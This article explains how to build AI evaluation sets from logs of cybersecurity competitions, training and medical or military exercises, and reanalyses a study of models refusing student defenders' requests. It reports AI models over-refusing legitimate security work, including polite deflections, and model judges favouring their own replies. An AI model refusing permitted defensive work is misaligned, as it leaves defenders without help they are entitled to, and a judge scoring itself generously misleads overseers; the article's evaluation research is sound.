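# Building AI evaluation sets from logs of professional exercises and competitions

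## Exercises, the records they leave, and why evaluators want them

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of requests and a scoring rule that people use to test how an AI model behaves. A bank choosing a chatbot for its website might collect 300 questions customers might ask, write down what an acceptable answer to each would contain, and put all 300 to every model on its shortlist. Safety researchers build their sets in much the same way, but they often score whether the model helps at all. A refusal is a response that declines the request, as when someone asks for a message that will scare an ex-partner into coming back and the model replies that it won't write one. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a request it should have helped with. For example, a parent who wants to store household cleaners safely asks which of them give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model answers only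 that it cannot discuss dangerous chemicals.

An exercise log records what participants typed, ran or asked during a professional exercise, competition or incident drill. Few safety tests start from such logs, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) takes its requests from 2,390 conversations with AI models at a US student cyber defence competition. It counts both hard refusals ("I can't help with that") and soft ones that deflect ("I'd recommend consulting a professional"), which can be polite enough to miss.

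### Where most safety tests get their requests

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 for testing or improving the safety of language models. People wrote 70 of them by hand, but those people were mostly the researchers who published the dataset. Another 26 were made from templates, which are sentences with gaps for a program to fill. Language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, generated all of the entries in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Röttger and colleagues call this a trend towards fully synthetic data, though such datasets are still only about a fifth of those released in that period. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so an invented request can stay in use for years.

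Very few of the 144 datasets contain naturalistic data, meaning exchanges in which people used a model as they ordinarily would. Crowdworkers and players in online contests supplied a small share. Röttger and colleagues argue that the shortage of naturalistic data undermines the ecological validity of safety tests, which is how well behaviour in a test carries over to the setting the test is meant to represent. They also doubt that templates or generation can reproduce the "messiness" of real use. The generated sets they saw came mostly from a model that is now several generations old, so that doubt deserves less weight today than their finding about where the requests came from.

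A synthetic prompt, in the broad sense, is any test request written by a researcher or generated by a model, rather than taken from someone doing a task. Researchers have good reasons to use them. HolisticBias, a bias test in the review, uses 26 sentence templates and about 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 test cases, more than any recording programme could collect for the same money. Researchers who write the prompts can also change one word and keep everything else the same. They don't need anyone's consent, because the prompts contain nobody's private words.

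A French medical project illustrates the difference in effort. For *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) recorded students rehearsing for clinical exams in which a candidate has a few minutes with someone playing a patient. Collecting 240 dialogues took 99 students, weekly practice sessions and clip-on microphones, and 15 people then corrected a sample of the transcripts. The researchers used language models to generate 792 more dialogues from the written exam scenarios, and could adjust the order of topics and how well the simulated doctor performed.

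Under the standard settings, the generated doctors scored suspiciously well, meeting between 75% and 87% of the examiners' criteria, depending on the model, against 69% for the real students. An automated judge also rated the dialogues from three of the four models as more natural than the recordings. Those ratings prove little, because the judge was itself a language model and the students playing patients were not actors. A similar French effort, *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026), acknowledges that its synthetic transcripts lack the hesitations, interruptions and unfinished turns of real recordings. GPT-4o wrote the transcripts, which could inflate the scores of models that write similarly.

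### The main kinds of exercise

Cybersecurity has a good supply of exercise logs, partly because participants do most of their work on computers that can record it. In a live defence competition, a blue team of defenders keeps a network running while a red team of attackers tries to break in. Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia has organised since 2010, is the largest international event of this type. According to *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025), each blue team spends two days defending more than 140 machines belonging to a fictional country. Teams score points for stopping attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services available.

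The published records of these events are mostly machine data. *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025) covers 31.6 hours of a run held before the 2024 exercise and contains 20 million network flows, each summarising one exchange between two machines. Dijk and colleagues add that the source material included more than 6 million log entries. Melella (2024), in *LSPR23*, describes the previous year's dataset of about 16 million flows, about 1.6 million of them labelled "malicious". The labels are possible because the organisers know what the red team did and when, which defenders of a real network rarely know. *Traffic and Log Data Captured During a Cyber Defense Exercise* (2020) provides network flows, Linux and Windows event logs, and the red team's attack schedule from Cyber Czech, a smaller exercise held over two days in March 2019 at Masaryk University in Brno. The files total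 274.5 MB.

In a capture the flag contest, or CTF, players solve security puzzles rather than face a live attacker, and they prove each solution by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new puzzles and 95 players. They gave the 41 players who joined their study an AI assistant that recorded every prompt and reply, and they analysed 2,299 messages. Evaluators of refusal want this kind of log. Refusal came up here without any test prompting it, when several players named the assistant's ethical restrictions as the most frustrating part of using it. Tang and colleagues are cautious about such complaints because AI agents working alone on the same puzzles did not run into the same trouble.

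Some evaluators enter the model in the contest itself instead of working from a log. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions in 2025, partly because human entrants provide a baseline and partly because the puzzles are new, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training. But a contest happens only once, while an evaluator with a log can give the same requests to next year's model and compare the results.

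Training on a simulated network resembles a competition without opponents. Trainees work through assignments on emulated machines, and the software records the commands they type. In *Dataset*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) published 13,446 of these records from 175 trainees at Masaryk University's exercises, and they later enlarged the collection to 21,762 records from 275 trainees. According to the accompanying article, *Dataset of Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021), the original data came from 27 training sessions. Each record holds a command with its arguments, the time, the working directory and the machine. Trainees typed the commands into two ordinary Linux shells and Metasploit, a toolkit for running attacks. Both versions of the collection average fewer than 80 commands per trainee, a fairly thin record of a training session.

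Tabletop exercises are discussion-based drills in which a team talks through its response to a crisis. Instructors move the story along with injects, which are pre-scripted messages such as an email reporting a data breach. In the drill that Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2024), in *From Paper to Platform*, ran with 91 students over three years, teams played a university's incident responders after employees had given their passwords to a phishing site. The researchers' web platform writes four log files for each team:

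- the injects the team received;
- its emails within the exercise;
- the actions it took with simulated tools, such as blocking an address;
- the milestones it reached.

The first year's run used shared documents and left no such logs, and organisers elsewhere have usually used pen and paper. Even on the platform, a team debates its decision aloud before one member acts, and none of the four files records that conversation.

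### What a record lacks as a prompt

Of these records, only a conversation with an AI assistant contains a ready-made prompt. For the others, an evaluator has to supply some or all of the request.

| Record | What it holds | What the evaluator has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an AI assistant | The request in the participant's own words | Nothing in the request itself |
| Email from an incident drill | A message to a fictional colleague | The instruction to the model, such as "draft a reply" |
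| Shell command | The command, its time and the machine | The whole request, including its wording and stated purpose |
| Network traffic | Addresses, times and volumes, sometimes content | A question, and a way to put the traffic into text |

Suppose a trainee ran a port scanner, a program that lists the services a machine exposes to the network. An evaluator could turn the record of that scan into "How do I see what's running on this server?" or "Give me a command to scan the target for open ports." Either would be a synthetic prompt about a real event, and a model might well answer one and refuse the other. The refusal rate would then depend on the evaluator's phrasing, a problem evaluators use logs to avoid.

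Command logs also have a selection problem, because they mostly record what people already knew how to type, while people presumably turn to an assistant for what they don't know. A trainee's failed and repeated commands may be a better guide than the successful ones to what the trainee would have asked, but inferring questions from them is still guesswork.

Researchers who test classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, don't have these problems. A classifier takes features of the log as its input, so nobody has to write a question. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues, 2024) used logs from 313 students to train and test eight classifiers that predict who will struggle with an exercise, and a decision tree did best. Melella reports that an existing classifier scored 0.997 on the 2023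 Locked Shields data by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The large traffic datasets are far better suited to testing classifiers than to studying refusal.

### Exercises outside cybersecurity

Medical and military exercises have also supplied material for testing AI, though the tests below measure accuracy and judgement, not refusal. The fullest case comes from emergency medicine, where Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *EgoEMS*, recorded 233 simulated emergencies, about 20 hours in all, with 62 participants, 46 of them emergency medical professionals. The participants wore chest cameras and smartwatches while they treated actors and manikins. Recording at scale was hard because the rescue squads relied on volunteers who often had to leave for real emergencies.

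The researchers then tested whether AI models could name the step under way in a stretch of recording, such as checking a pulse or switching on a defibrillator. The best model trained for the task was right 62.3% of the time, while Qwen-2.5, a general-purpose model without that training, was right 38.3% of the time. In a related test of following the steps as they unfolded, a GPT-4o system given only the audio reached 38%, compared with 61% for the best system with video and motion data. Weerasinghe and colleagues attributed the gap to responders not always saying what they were doing. A log that consists only of words would also miss these unspoken actions.

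Researchers have also tested AI graders on clinical examinations, on a much smaller scale. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) used ten recorded encounters with 174 expert-scored items. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician each assess 12 encounters against the same list of 74 elements. In both studies, the participants talked to a simulated patient, and the researchers prompted the AI.

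In wargames, the exercise's briefing can form the basis of the prompt, and the participants' choices can be the standard for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. Of the 21 actions open to a team, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o chose nine, so on this measure the more capable models resembled the humans less. All three models are long superseded. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a nuclear crisis with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the opposing leaders. Because models play both sides, such a simulation produces no human record of its own, and Payne argues that the method is useful only if researchers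 calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

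## Turning a log into a test, step by step

To make an evaluation set from a log, an evaluator decides which requests to keep, how to put them to a new model and how to score the replies. Each decision can change the result. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these decisions in unusual detail. The Carnegie Mellon study examined what people ask chatbots about digital security and privacy, and how good the answers are. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. These users are members of the general public, probably more interested in technology than most, and not professionals in an exercise. The steps are the same for an exercise log, but some choices that suited this study would spoil a test of refusals.

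| Step in the Carnegie Mellon study | What remained |
|---|---|
| Take the version of WildChat without toxic conversations | 3.2 million conversations |
| Keep only English | 1.6 million conversations |
| Separate the users' messages, drop duplicates and blanks | 2.3 million prompts |
| Drop very long prompts and known jailbreak openings | 1.7 million prompts |
| Classify by subject | 14,727 prompts on security and privacy |
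| Pick requests for advice, 30 for each of nine topics | 270 prompts for scoring |

### Collecting, splitting and removing duplicates

A log shows only what people chose to ask the assistant they had. If it refuses someone's first question about malware, they may stop asking such questions for the rest of the day, and the log will contain few of them. Some people also use an assistant far more than others. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month log of 3,090 GPT-4 queries from 45 security analysts, only some of whom kept using the model. A test built from that log would overrepresent the habits of the analysts who used the model most.

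Kim and colleagues treated every user message as a separate prompt. This rule is simple to apply, but a message can contain two requests, or none ("thanks, that worked"). It can also be mostly pasted text, and the longest message in WildChat was 700,000 characters long. The researchers read the 200 longest prompts and 500 random ones, found no security prompts longer than 7,000 characters, and dropped everything above that length. The same cutoff could remove relevant prompts from a competition log, because a defender may well paste a long configuration file above a one-line question.

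Removing duplicates changes what the score means. If eight teams ask the same question about the same attack, keeping all eight copies measures the share of all requests that a model refuses, while keeping one measures the share of distinct requests it refuses. Either is defensible if the evaluator reports which one was used. Retries make the log over-represent requests the original assistant declined, because a player who rewords a question three times after a refusal leaves four versions of it. Keeping only the first version would avoid this.

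Evaluators often remove near-duplicates too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, pooled harmful prompts from two public test sets and dropped any whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one. Applied to an exercise log, that rule could delete one of two requests that differ only in the word "exploit", and a study of sensitive terms needs both.

### Filtering and classifying

WildChat had already lost about a third of its conversations before Kim and colleagues started. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* gives a count of 3,199,860 conversations, down from 4,743,336 in the full version. OpenAI's moderation service or a program called Detoxify had flagged the rest as toxic. Removing them probably did little harm to a study of advice quality, since questions like how to turn off WhatsApp's read receipts rarely trigger a toxicity filter.

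Filtering out flagged requests would remove some of the requests that a study of refusals most needs. Suppose a log holds 1,000 requests, 100 of them flagged, and two models each refuse 5% of the 900 unflagged ones. Model A also refuses 40 of the flagged requests, and model B refuses 10. On the whole log, A refuses 8.5% and B refuses 5.5%, but after filtering, both refuse 5%.

How badly this would distort a cybersecurity test depends on how many of the flagged conversations concern security. Much of what such filters catch is probably sexual or abusive talk, so losing that third may distort the test less than its size suggests. But later steps in the Carnegie Mellon procedure would add to the distortion. The researchers removed prompts that began with known jailbreak openings, text written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and told their classifier to reject any clear jailbreak. They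 also left coding requests out of the scored set.

If an evaluator keeps the flagged requests, someone has to label which ones deserve help before a refusal can count as an over-refusal, because models should refuse some of them. For WildChat, the evaluator would also have to apply for access, and *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* warns applicants that vague reasons such as "for research purposes" will not be enough.

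Kim and colleagues had two language models label each of 1.7 million prompts to find the security prompts, with GPT-5.2 breaking ties. On 500 prompts that the researchers had labelled themselves, 98% of the prompts the classifier picked belonged in the set (its precision), and it found 86% of those that belonged (its recall). The researchers also read 500 rejected prompts on which the first two models had disagreed. They found 48 that belonged in the set, all similar to prompts already there.

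The recall and precision figures may not hold for WildChat as a whole. Security prompts are rare in WildChat, so the researchers filled their 500-prompt test set with prompts that contained security keywords. Recall was therefore measured on people who know the vocabulary, and the classifier may more often miss someone who writes that their laptop "has been acting weird". About 15% of the test prompts concerned security, but the classifier picked under 1% of the full 1.7 million. With so many irrelevant prompts, even a very low rate of false alarms could reduce precision, though irrelevant prompts without security keywords are presumably easier to reject.

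The classifier's instructions would need rewriting for a competition, because under them it rejects a purely operational request, such as how to use a feature, unless the user states a security concern. A defender who asks how to list the scheduled tasks on a Windows machine may be looking for an attacker's hidden program, but has no reason to say so when everyone in the exercise is doing the same.

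Finally, the researchers read 1,659 prompts by hand until they had 30 requests for advice in each of nine topics. Equal numbers make the topics easy to compare, but they also give online harassment (336 prompts in the log) the same weight as network and system security (4,847). An evaluator who wants the refusal rate for a typical request would have to weight each topic by its share of the log.

### Keeping context and replaying

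Kim and colleagues tested every prompt without its conversation, so that an old model's replies could not steer the new one. But some prompts, such as "now do the same for the other server", make no sense alone. To measure how common these were, they checked all 171 security prompts in 100 conversations that contained them. Only 10, or 5.8%, depended on what came before. This probably underestimates how often people rely on context, because the classifier saw each message alone and was instructed to exclude anything too vague to interpret. The share could be much higher in a live exercise, where a team may work on one intrusion for hours.

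Earlier turns contain the old assistant's answers, and a new model may be more likely to refuse a request if there is a refusal three messages back. But earlier turns can also show that the user is defending a network, which a request for malware code would not show on its own. An evaluator could instead rewrite each request so that it stands alone, but this would make it partly synthetic. Developers face the same choice when they replay past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave after release.

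Replay means giving a recorded request, with any earlier turns, to a new model and scoring its answer. Kim and colleagues ignored the original replies in WildChat, which came from outdated models, and put their 270 prompts to five newer ones. They left the models on their default settings, with web search on for the three commercial ones, to match what an ordinary user would get. If the organisers of an exercise gave the assistant standing instructions, such as a note that its users are students in a competition, a replay without those instructions tests a different product from the one the participants used.

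Models also vary from one run to the next. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same label (refusal, partial help or full help) on every run. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends ten runs when combining results from several temperatures into one figure. These were small models facing openly harmful requests, so the percentages may not carry over to large models and ambiguous requests, but the reason for repeating runs still applies.

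Kim and colleagues ran each prompt ten times per model, for 2,700 replies from each. The repeats revealed contradictions that a single run would have missed. When asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 once replied that it guarantees encryption and a verified domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10.

However, running one prompt ten times gives less information than running ten different prompts once each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging the runs for each question first and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Ten runs per question cut the variance of the final score by 60% compared with one run, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds,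 and the rest can be reduced only by adding questions.

### Scoring the replies

Collecting 2,700 replies from each of five models gives 13,500 replies, more than most teams can read. Evaluators therefore score the replies automatically and check the scoring against human labels on a sample. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common tools for detecting refusals: a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a small classifier trained to spot refusals, and a general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

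A phrase list takes little compute and always gives the same text the same label, but it also makes simple mistakes. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a filter for apologies that counts a medical reply as a refusal because it opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort". In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), the original pattern missed some replies because they had a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the pattern had a straight one.

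Phrase lists vary widely in accuracy. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase list with human labels on replies to 50 harmful instructions, and the list caught only 36% of the refusals, against 84% for a trained classifier. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest, a public set built around harmless questions that sound dangerous, and found that a phrase list matched the human consensus on 90.0% of replies and a trained classifier on 96.3%. The gap between the two studies is most likely due to style, since a phrase list works when the tested model refuses in stock phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase lists for measuring over-refusal on XSTest, partly because their results are easier to reproduce than a commercial judge's. But its list undercounts refusals by a model without chat training, which does not reliably use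 the usual phrases. In the competition study, Campbell and colleagues used patterns that agreed with human labels on 80% of a checked sample.

People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, pairs of annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of replies. They split over replies that asked for clarification, or that admitted a limitation and then offered partial help. The classifier called these refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), an automatic panel and three people labelled the same 50 replies, and the panel matched the human majority on 45. The panel called the other five refusals and the majority did not, but the three people disagreed among themselves on all five. A study of over-refusal would do better to score partial help as its own category than to count it as either a refusal or a non-refusal.

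Discarding replies on which a judge gives inconsistent verdicts can make the judge look more accurate by removing difficult cases. *CompOrca* (2026) ran a judge five times over 450 examples, a third of them chosen because the judge had been inconsistent on them, and kept only those with five identical verdicts. Agreement with human labels rose from 83.3% to 92.0%, but only because this filter removed 150 difficult examples. In a refusal study, the discarded replies could easily include polite deflections. A judge may also decline to grade a reply about an attack, so *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used a phrase list followed by human review.

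Kim and colleagues scored the quality of replies, which needs more than a yes-or-no judgment. For each prompt, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each drafted a checklist of questions about what a good reply would contain, and two researchers merged the drafts. Three model judges then used the merged checklist to score each reply from 1 to 10, where 7 or more counts as good.

| Model | Average score | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | GPT as judge | Prompts averaging 7 or more |
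|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 8.27 | 9.04 | 8.71 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 8.20 | 9.11 | 8.24 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 8.32 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 7.49 | 8.37 | 7.85 | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 6.34 | 6.84 | 6.94 | 47% |

Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their own replies the highest marks. The researchers noticed this after a first round with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, and averaged the scores of three judges to reduce the bias. The average still includes each commercial model's scores for its own replies. When each pair of commercial models is judged only by the third, GPT-5.5 stays first but Claude moves ahead of Gemini. The gap between the commercial models and Llama 4 is far too large for this bias to explain, but the order of the top three is uncertain.

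Model judges can favor their own replies even when they grade with a checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a reply contains a comma. Some judges were still over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a reply when it was their own. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Hiding the model's name does little to reduce the bias, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which revealing the names slightly reduced it. Evaluators can avoid the most obvious problem by choosing judges from model families that aren't being tested.

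A checklist can also reward refusal. One prompt in the Carnegie Mellon set asks how to keep a small computer safe from a police raid and make it last for years. The first item on its checklist requires the reply to refuse help with concealment, while later items call for advice on cooling and backups, so a single score mixes caution with usefulness. The judges also disagreed about when a model should have refused. On one request involving sending pornography to strangers, Gemini judged that Llama 4 had wrongly helped in four of ten runs, GPT-5.5 in three and Claude in one.

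If an evaluator knows how often a scoring tool errs, some of the damage is repairable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which for refusals looks like this:

true refusal rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a tool flags 10% of replies as refusals, and a human-labelled sample shows that it catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 5% of helpful replies. The corrected rate is (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 6%. When refusals are rare, false alarms can make up a large part of the count. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that evaluators should not assume the same error rates for every model. If one model apologises when it refuses and another deflects politely, a phrase list will catch more of the first model's refusals,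 so that model will seem to refuse more often even if both refuse at the same rate.

### How many requests the log is really worth

The usual margin of error is valid only if each request is a separate piece of evidence, and requests from one team are related. The team's members face the same attacks on the same machines, and they may share habits of phrasing, such as opening every prompt with "I'm on the blue team". If a model refuses one of their requests, it is more likely to refuse the next.

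Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent requests that would give the same precision. The formula follows from the one in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, where the clusters are groups of students:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per team, and r is the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same team. Every prompt counts in full when r is 0, while all of a team's prompts together count as one when r is 1.

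If a log has 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of ten teams, and r is a modest 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the log is worth about 168 independent prompts. If the model refused 20% of the prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent prompts. In education research, r usually falls between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the same log would be worth only 48 prompts. Collecting more prompts from the same teams soon stops helping, because with ten teams and r at 0.05, the effective size can never exceed 200.

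Evaluators don't have to guess r. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that estimates the dependence from the scores. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Few competitions have 50 teams. With ten, an evaluator can at least report all ten refusal rates so that readers can see the spread.

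These steps all depend on the log recording who sent each prompt. The full version of WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, which could be used to roughly group prompts by user. Campbell and colleagues knew which team sent each prompt, since they compared refusal rates with teams' competition scores, but they treated the prompts as independent in their main significance tests.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to differences between teams. If every model answers the same prompts, an evaluator can take the difference between models on each prompt and cluster those differences by team. A team that asks unusually risky questions raises every model's refusal rate, so much of that effect cancels out in the differences. Miller sets out the method for two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to more and demonstrates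 it on six models and 1,497 questions.

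## The cyber defence competition study and what its numbers support

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), organised by the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), is a yearly contest in which teams of US students run a fictional company's computer network while professional hackers attack it. The contest began with five schools in 2005 and now draws over 230 colleges and universities, according to NCCDC's *Sponsorship Opportunities*. Nine regional winners and a wild card chosen from the runners-up meet in a national final each spring, according to NCCDC's *2025 CCDC Sponsor Opportunities*. In the April 2025 final, the fictional company was a biotechnology firm. UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025) quotes the winning captain, who said that some of the team had never done anything in cybersecurity before that season.

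Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), each team has up to eight students, and volunteers play the company's customers and employees. Teams earn points by keeping required services available and completing business tasks, and they lose points when the red team breaks in. They can reduce that penalty with a thorough incident report, which must cover what the attackers reached, which passwords they cracked and how to repair the damage. Defenders therefore have good reason to ask about attack methods. Attacking any system outside the team's own network brings immediate disqualification.

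*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the 2026 final. Alex Levinson, a leader of the red team, said there that organisers expect the team to attack with custom malware the students have never seen. He and Dan Borges, who was also on the red team that year, are co-authors of the competition study. Anthropic notes that the live attackers set these competitions apart from the other contests it has entered, which offer a fixed set of challenges.

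### How the study labelled the conversations

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, published their study in March 2026. Each of its 2,390 conversations has one request and one reply. The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the publicly downloadable Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024 and their developers have long since replaced them, so the results are a historical record.

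A program did the labelling by searching for fixed words and phrases. It looked for 11 sensitive terms, which are words common in both attack and defence: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, c2, obfuscate and evasion. ("C2" is short for command and control, the channel attackers use to direct the machines they have taken over.) It also looked for 11 authorization signals, which are words or phrases indicating that the user has permission, including "blue team", "authorized", "our network" and "competition".

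Both lists are crude. One includes "shell", the ordinary name for a command line, and "dump", which is often a copy of a database. It omits "malware", "backdoor" and "hack", and because the program matched whole words, it probably missed plurals such as "exploits". The other list, of authorization signals, includes "defender", which presumably also catches questions about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program.

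The program sorted requests into eight tasks in much the same way. If a request fitted several tasks, the program assigned it to whichever of them came first on a fixed list that starts with malware analysis and ends with log analysis. A student's question about how to search a log for malware would therefore count as malware analysis.

### What the study found

The models refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Campbell and colleagues treat every request as legitimate, so they count every refusal as an over-refusal.

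| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a sensitive term | 30.5% |
| Without a sensitive term | 11.2% |
| With an authorization signal | 21.8% |
| Without an authorization signal | 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening a machine's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
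| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused requests containing a sensitive term 2.72 times as often as other requests. The paper calls the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they contain requests about different things, so the comparison shows only that the terms are correlated with refusals. A rewriting experiment in the same paper is better evidence about cause. The same caution applies to authorization signals. Students may be more likely to mention the competition when they expect a refusal, which would make these signals more common in riskier requests even if models ignored them.

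The task figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how many requests each task had. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could come from as few as 16 requests, with 7 refused. In that case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 67%. The zero for log analysis is also less informative than it looks, because log questions that mentioned malware, a breach, a password or a firewall had already been assigned to other tasks.

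In a company blog post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) makes two claims that the paper does not support. The first is that the 12.2% counts only outright refusals, and that the problem is larger once vague, unhelpful answers are included. The paper's 12.2% already includes vague answers and polite deflections. The second is that models seemed somewhat more likely to help when a student described an attack in progress. The researchers labelled which requests did this, but the paper reports no result for it.

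### The counts behind the percentages

For the comparisons by wording, Campbell and colleagues give percentages without the counts behind them. A reader can recover the counts by arithmetic, because they have to be whole numbers that add up to 291 refusals in 2,390 conversations. Only one solution fits the published rates for sensitive terms:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a sensitive term | 36 | 82 | 118 |
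| Without a sensitive term | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
| All conversations | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

The paper's chi-square statistic supports this solution. Chi-square measures how far a table of counts departs from the counts expected if the two features were unrelated. The recovered counts give 37.2 with the usual correction for small samples, compared with the published value of 37.3.

Of the 291 refusals, 255 (88%) were replies to requests with none of the 11 words. The models refused 11.2% of such requests. If they had refused the other 118 requests at the same rate, there would have been about 23 fewer refusals, and the overall rate would have been 11.2% instead of 12.2%. The words made a large difference to the few requests that contained them, but they account for only a small share of all refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these words as "the dominant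 predictor of refusal".

Some of the 255 requests probably contained alarming words that were not among the 11 on the list. The one refused request that the paper prints in full is for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and it contains none of the listed words.

Requests with both a sensitive term and an authorization signal had the highest refusal rate of any wording, 50%, compared with 28.7% for those with a sensitive term alone. Campbell and colleagues call this interaction "particularly striking". But the only counts that fit these rates are 5 refusals in 10 requests and 31 in 108. If authorization signals made no difference, ten requests drawn at random from these 118 would include five or more refusals about 15% of the time. Ten requests are too few to show that requests with both are refused more often than those with a sensitive term alone.

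The figures for authorization signals as a whole are slightly inconsistent. The counts that best fit the refusal rates of 21.8% with a signal and 11.6% without are 29 refusals in 133 requests and 262 in 2,257. Those counts give a chi-square of 11.3, but the published value is 9.23, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Either value would be strong evidence of a difference in refusal rates if the requests were independent.

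The requests are not independent, since many came from the same teams. If there were ten teams, and the results for two requests from the same team had a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size formula would divide the authorization chi-square by about 1.6. That would reduce the published 9.23 to 5.7, still above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.20, it would fall to 2.7, which is not significant, while the chi-square for sensitive terms would stay above 11. This correction is pessimistic, because each team presumably sent requests both with and without signals, so differences between teams partly cancel out. The evidence on sensitive terms is still clearly stronger than the evidence on authorization.

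### Why the words predict refusals so poorly

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

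| What the classifier knew | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the request, plus the study's labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding alone | 0.827 |
| The study's labels | 0.669 |
| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Sensitive terms and authorization signals | 0.572 |
| Task | 0.569 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar numbers. Embeddings predicted refusals well, while the word lists did little better than chance. The researchers concluded that the models were responding to how close a text's meaning was to harmful content, and not only to keywords.

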